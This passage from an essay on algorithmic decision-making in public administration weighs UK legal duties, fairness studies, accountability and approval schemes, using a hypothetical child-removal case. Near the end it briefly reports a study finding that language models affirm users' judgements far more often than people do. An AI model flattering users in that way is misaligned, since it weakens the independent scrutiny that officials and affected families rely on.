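Section 35a does not cover a system that only advises an official, as Lind's does, but two older duties in English law do apply to advice. The first, the duty not to fetter discretion, requires an official to consider each case on its merits and be prepared to depart from her agency's policy. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) applies this duty to automated decisions. He explains that an agency may follow a general policy if it is still willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. The second duty requires the official to make the decision herself. She may take advice but must not let the adviser dictate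 the result. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp".

Sales's conditions for using an automated system lawfully resemble the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement. Lind would not meet them because she never opened Pryce's medical notes. Sales also doubts that AI is currently suited to evaluative questions, such as whether someone is "of good character". But he recognises that consistency has value, and that a person sometimes has a right to a decision that follows the state's policy. An agency may therefore give its officials a score, as long as they remain willing to depart from it.

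The other duty is to make adequate inquiries. It comes from the *Tameside* case (1977), which Huq (2026) applies to AI in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the education minister ordered the council to go back to the original plan.

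Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

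Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, an authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How thorough the inquiry must be depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. This duty would help people who fall outside the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions because an official was meaningfully involved. Suppose a system rates Ana's risk as 9 out of 10. The service would need to send someone to see the family, and also find out what a 9 predicts, whether anyone has tested the system on local families, and how many children with that rating came to no harm.

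The duty is limited, because courts let the authority choose its inquiries and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can become stricter when an authority relies heavily on a system, because information about the system's reliability may then be essential to a rational decision. A recent case on the detention of migrants gives this view some support. According to *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026), the case suggests that the Home Secretary's duty of inquiry is sometimes more onerous than people had thought.

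In practice, Ana's parents still can't challenge the service's reliance on a score they have never heard of. Parliament may eventually change the rules. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has chosen automated decisions in the public sector as one of its new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer.

### Attention to the individual case

The duty not to fetter discretion assumes that each case deserves its own attention. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses the term individual justice for the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. Hermstrüwer (2020), in *Fairnessprinzipien der algorithmischen Verwaltung*, a German article on fairness in automated administration, describes the same tension between individual justice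 and the general outputs of a model.

Suppose Ana has missed four medical appointments. In earlier families, missed appointments may often have gone with neglect, but Ana missed hers because the clinic moved across the city and her mother had stopped driving after a seizure. The designers could add a field for this, but the next family would have a different reason. The argument is weaker against newer systems than against a fixed list of fields, because a language model could read the mother's explanation in the case notes, though somebody would still have had to ask her for it.

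Sales adds an argument about dignity. Predictive models often rest on the assumption that past behaviour is the best guide to future behaviour, so they do not account for a person's capacity to change. If Ana's father stopped drinking a year ago, he can reasonably want someone to consider whether he has changed, not only how often men with his record relapse.

One objection is that social workers generalise too. An experienced one will compare Ana's parents with families she remembers, and her memory is a smaller and less representative sample than the agency's records. Binns's position can still hold if the social worker can notice when the comparison doesn't fit and find out why. But if she has no time to do that, she offers Ana little individual justice.

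Another objection is that attention to individuals can defeat the purpose of a policy. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who set a policy's goals from the officials who decide cases. They show that officials can work against the goals even when they are allowed to change only a limited share of recommendations. Suppose a government wants more women in work, and its algorithm offers 50 of 100 training places to women. If officials give ten of those places to men who impressed them at interview, women get 40 places, a fifth fewer, though each change may have seemed reasonable on its own. The paper proposes defining the officials' role clearly and explaining the policy's aims to them, which seems better than removing their discretion.

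### How fair people think it is

People are more willing to accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair, so some researchers have tested how much human involvement people want. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), a study from a Max Planck Institute in Germany, described government decisions to people online and asked them to rate the fairness of the procedure. The decisions concerned predictive policing, school admissions, and matching refugees with places to live. Participants did not know how any case had turned out.

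The study compared four procedures: a person decided alone, a person used the algorithm's assessment as additional information, a person usually relied on the algorithm, or the algorithm decided alone. Participants gave the highest ratings to the person who used the algorithm as additional information, and the lowest to the algorithm alone. Their ratings seemed to differ little between a person who decided alone and one who usually relied on the algorithm. The ratings of the four procedures differed partly because participants thought some were more accurate than others.

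*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Its 7,651 participants rated algorithms as less fair than human judges in sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even if the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation, though among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal review makes a flawed system seem legitimate.

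These participants judged descriptions, and someone who has just lost a benefit might be harder to satisfy. Still, public acceptance is poor evidence that a reviewer does enough, because an agency could gain most of the approval by adding an official like Lind without giving her more time to read the file.

### Comparing software with real officials

Arguments for human judgement can make officials sound better than they are. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that a government should compare a system with the officials it actually has, who get tired, favour information that confirms their beliefs and disagree with one another. Decisions on American disability benefits, for example, differ markedly from one official to the next. If clerks got 2% of 100,000 travel pass applications wrong and software got 0.5% wrong, keeping the clerks would mean 1,500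 more mistakes.

Coglianese and Lai also find no general obstacle in American law. To decide what procedure the Constitution requires, courts weigh the person's interests, the risk of error and the government's costs. A cheaper and more accurate system would probably pass this test, and they suggest that courts might one day even require one.

They attach conditions, though. The agency needs enough money and expertise, a goal it can state mathematically, and plenty of data that represent the people it will assess. It should then ask whether the system would do the task better and how it would affect both the people it deals with and society more widely. The post office might accept a few more sorting mistakes to save a lot of money, but a regulator looking for safety risks on oil rigs should not make the same trade.

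Ana's case fails the condition about goals, and probably the one about data. A system could predict whether somebody will report her family again within two years. But the service has to weigh the danger at home against the harm of separating a small child from her parents, and nobody has agreed how much danger justifies that harm. The service also can't observe how the children it removed would have fared at home.

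A supporter of automation could answer that social workers already make this trade-off without stating it, and that stating it would at least open it to criticism. This is a good reason for the service to publish its priorities, but a weaker reason to automate the decision, because a weighting that is right for most families could still be wrong for Ana's. Studies of whether officials improve on algorithms have had mixed results, so any comparison of the two also has to be specific to the task.

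### Decisions that must stay with a person

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require contextual moral judgement. It argues that a person must take part in making these decisions, even if an algorithm is clearly better at them, and that reviewing the output afterwards is not sufficient.

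The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether people judge better, but argue that somebody must answer for the decision. An agency can log and test a system's outputs, but nobody can punish the system or vote it out. As systems improve, officials also find it harder to justify disagreeing with them, which makes it harder to keep a person in charge.

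Engin and colleagues reject the objection that the system's decisions are already human because people wrote its rules. They reply that rules written in advance don't settle these cases. They also argue that having a second AI check the first doesn't help, since it only adds another system that can't bear responsibility. The objection they consider strongest is that software can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but maintain that these advantages improve the output without making anyone answerable for it.

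The boundary is harder to defend than the principle, and Engin and colleagues leave its exact position in fields such as welfare and child protection for later work. If meeting any one of their criteria is enough to place a decision in the core, then the core includes an ordinary parking fine, which is coercive, and perhaps an age check for a state pension. Involving a person in these decisions would delay them while adding hardly any judgement.

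A government could instead include a decision in the core only if it has a grave consequence and involves a judgement that nobody can specify in advance. This would cover Ana's removal and exclude the parking fine. But legislators could then avoid the core by writing a rigid rule, for example that the service must remove any child whose parent has two convictions for violence. No judgement would be left to delegate, and children would be worse off. To prevent this, legislators would have to ask whether a decision ought to involve judgement, as well as whether the current law leaves room for any.

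### Who takes the blame

Making one person answer for a decision can be unfair to them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an official who takes the blame can protect the system and the people who chose it.

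Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him with a suspect. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. As Green accepts, the officers could have investigated more thoroughly before the arrest. An Australian aged-care official who signs a funding level she may not change is therefore a clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

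Organisations can also pass blame to each other. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

Suppose the service wrongly removes Ana from her family. If the social worker had a week to investigate and never visited the family, much of the blame is hers. If she had twenty minutes and a manager who questioned every departure from the score, most of the blame belongs to the manager. If the developer knew that the system sometimes confused families with the same surname and kept quiet, the developer should answer for that. A non-delegable core would not by itself change who is to blame. If the service gave the social worker the decision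 without the time to make it, she could exercise very little judgement, though the service could still blame her.

### Approval before use

Green would place more responsibility on the leaders who adopt a system. He points out that agencies often introduce algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then expect the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. He also finds the reasoning in the *Loomis* case circular. As he reads it, the court let judges use risk scores only if the scores did not alter their decisions, which would make the scores useless.

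Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify this in writing. Some uses would cross a "red line", and he would ban police facial recognition altogether. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm should be trusted. Trust would require rigorous testing and openness about how the algorithm works, with stricter tests where mistakes matter more.

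| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test the combination, first in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would also need a plan to monitor officials once the system is in use. It would then publish its report, and could not go ahead without democratic approval. Under a similar procedure in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's consent to use surveillance technology. National agencies could publish their plans and respond to public comments, as American agencies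 do with new regulations.

This would be slow, and the public might approve a system for poor reasons. Councillors may find a human reviewer as reassuring as Chen's participants did, and a majority may not mind a tool that mostly affects a minority. Green's scheme partly protects against both problems, because the red lines limit what a majority can approve and the agency needs evidence that its reviewers are effective. He acknowledges that getting the public properly involved remains difficult. Even if the public approved the system, the decision about Ana could still be wrong, so the legal duties would still matter in her case.

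Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships between people, including officials, their colleagues, the developers and the people whose cases the officials decide. Officials learn by asking each other for advice, but a precise score or a well-written answer may make them feel that they don't need to. Banks cites a study that found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. If Ana's social worker discussed the missed appointments with a sceptical colleague, she might think to ask about the clinic. An experiment on social workers working alone would not capture this, which is a reason to also test officials working with others.

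Colleagues can also reinforce each other's mistakes. Coglianese and Lai list groupthink, in which a desire for consensus suppresses dissent, among the failings of human administration. Banks's approach partly allows for this, because it values professional relationships even when they involve conflict. A child-protection service could apply this approach by asking one person at each case meeting to argue against the score.

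### The travel pass and the child

The table applies the five positions to both decisions.

| Position | Travel pass at 65 | Removal of a child |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate where there is no discretion | Automate, and give disputed records to a person | A person decides |
| Keep a person for individual justice | A person adds little unless the facts are unusual | A person decides, after hearing the family |
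| Delegate where the system performs better | Automate if the software makes fewer mistakes than clerks | A person decides, since nobody can yet show that a system does it better |
| Keep a non-delegable core | Probably outside the core | Inside the core |
| Require justification and approval | Automate if the software is trustworthy | People decide, with a tool only if research shows a benefit |

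Under all five positions, the city may automate the travel pass as long as a resident can get a person to correct a mistake, but a person must decide whether to remove Ana. The answer on Ana is least firm under Coglianese and Lai's approach, because an agreed goal and better data could change it. Engin and colleagues would keep a person making that decision however good the system became.

Views differ more on whether the social worker should see a score before she decides. Coglianese and Lai would favour showing her one if it led to better decisions than she makes now. Engin and colleagues could accept this if she kept real authority. Green would first want evidence from social workers, and Huq would want the service to know how reliable the score is.

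The agreement also covers only the decision to remove a child, although Ana could be harmed by staying at home. If software had given the two reports a low priority, perhaps nobody would have visited, and a court would have had no removal order to examine. Engin and colleagues count child-protection referrals among the decisions a person must make. On Coglianese and Lai's approach, however, a service with more reports than its staff can read might protect more children by letting software choose which ones staff read first.
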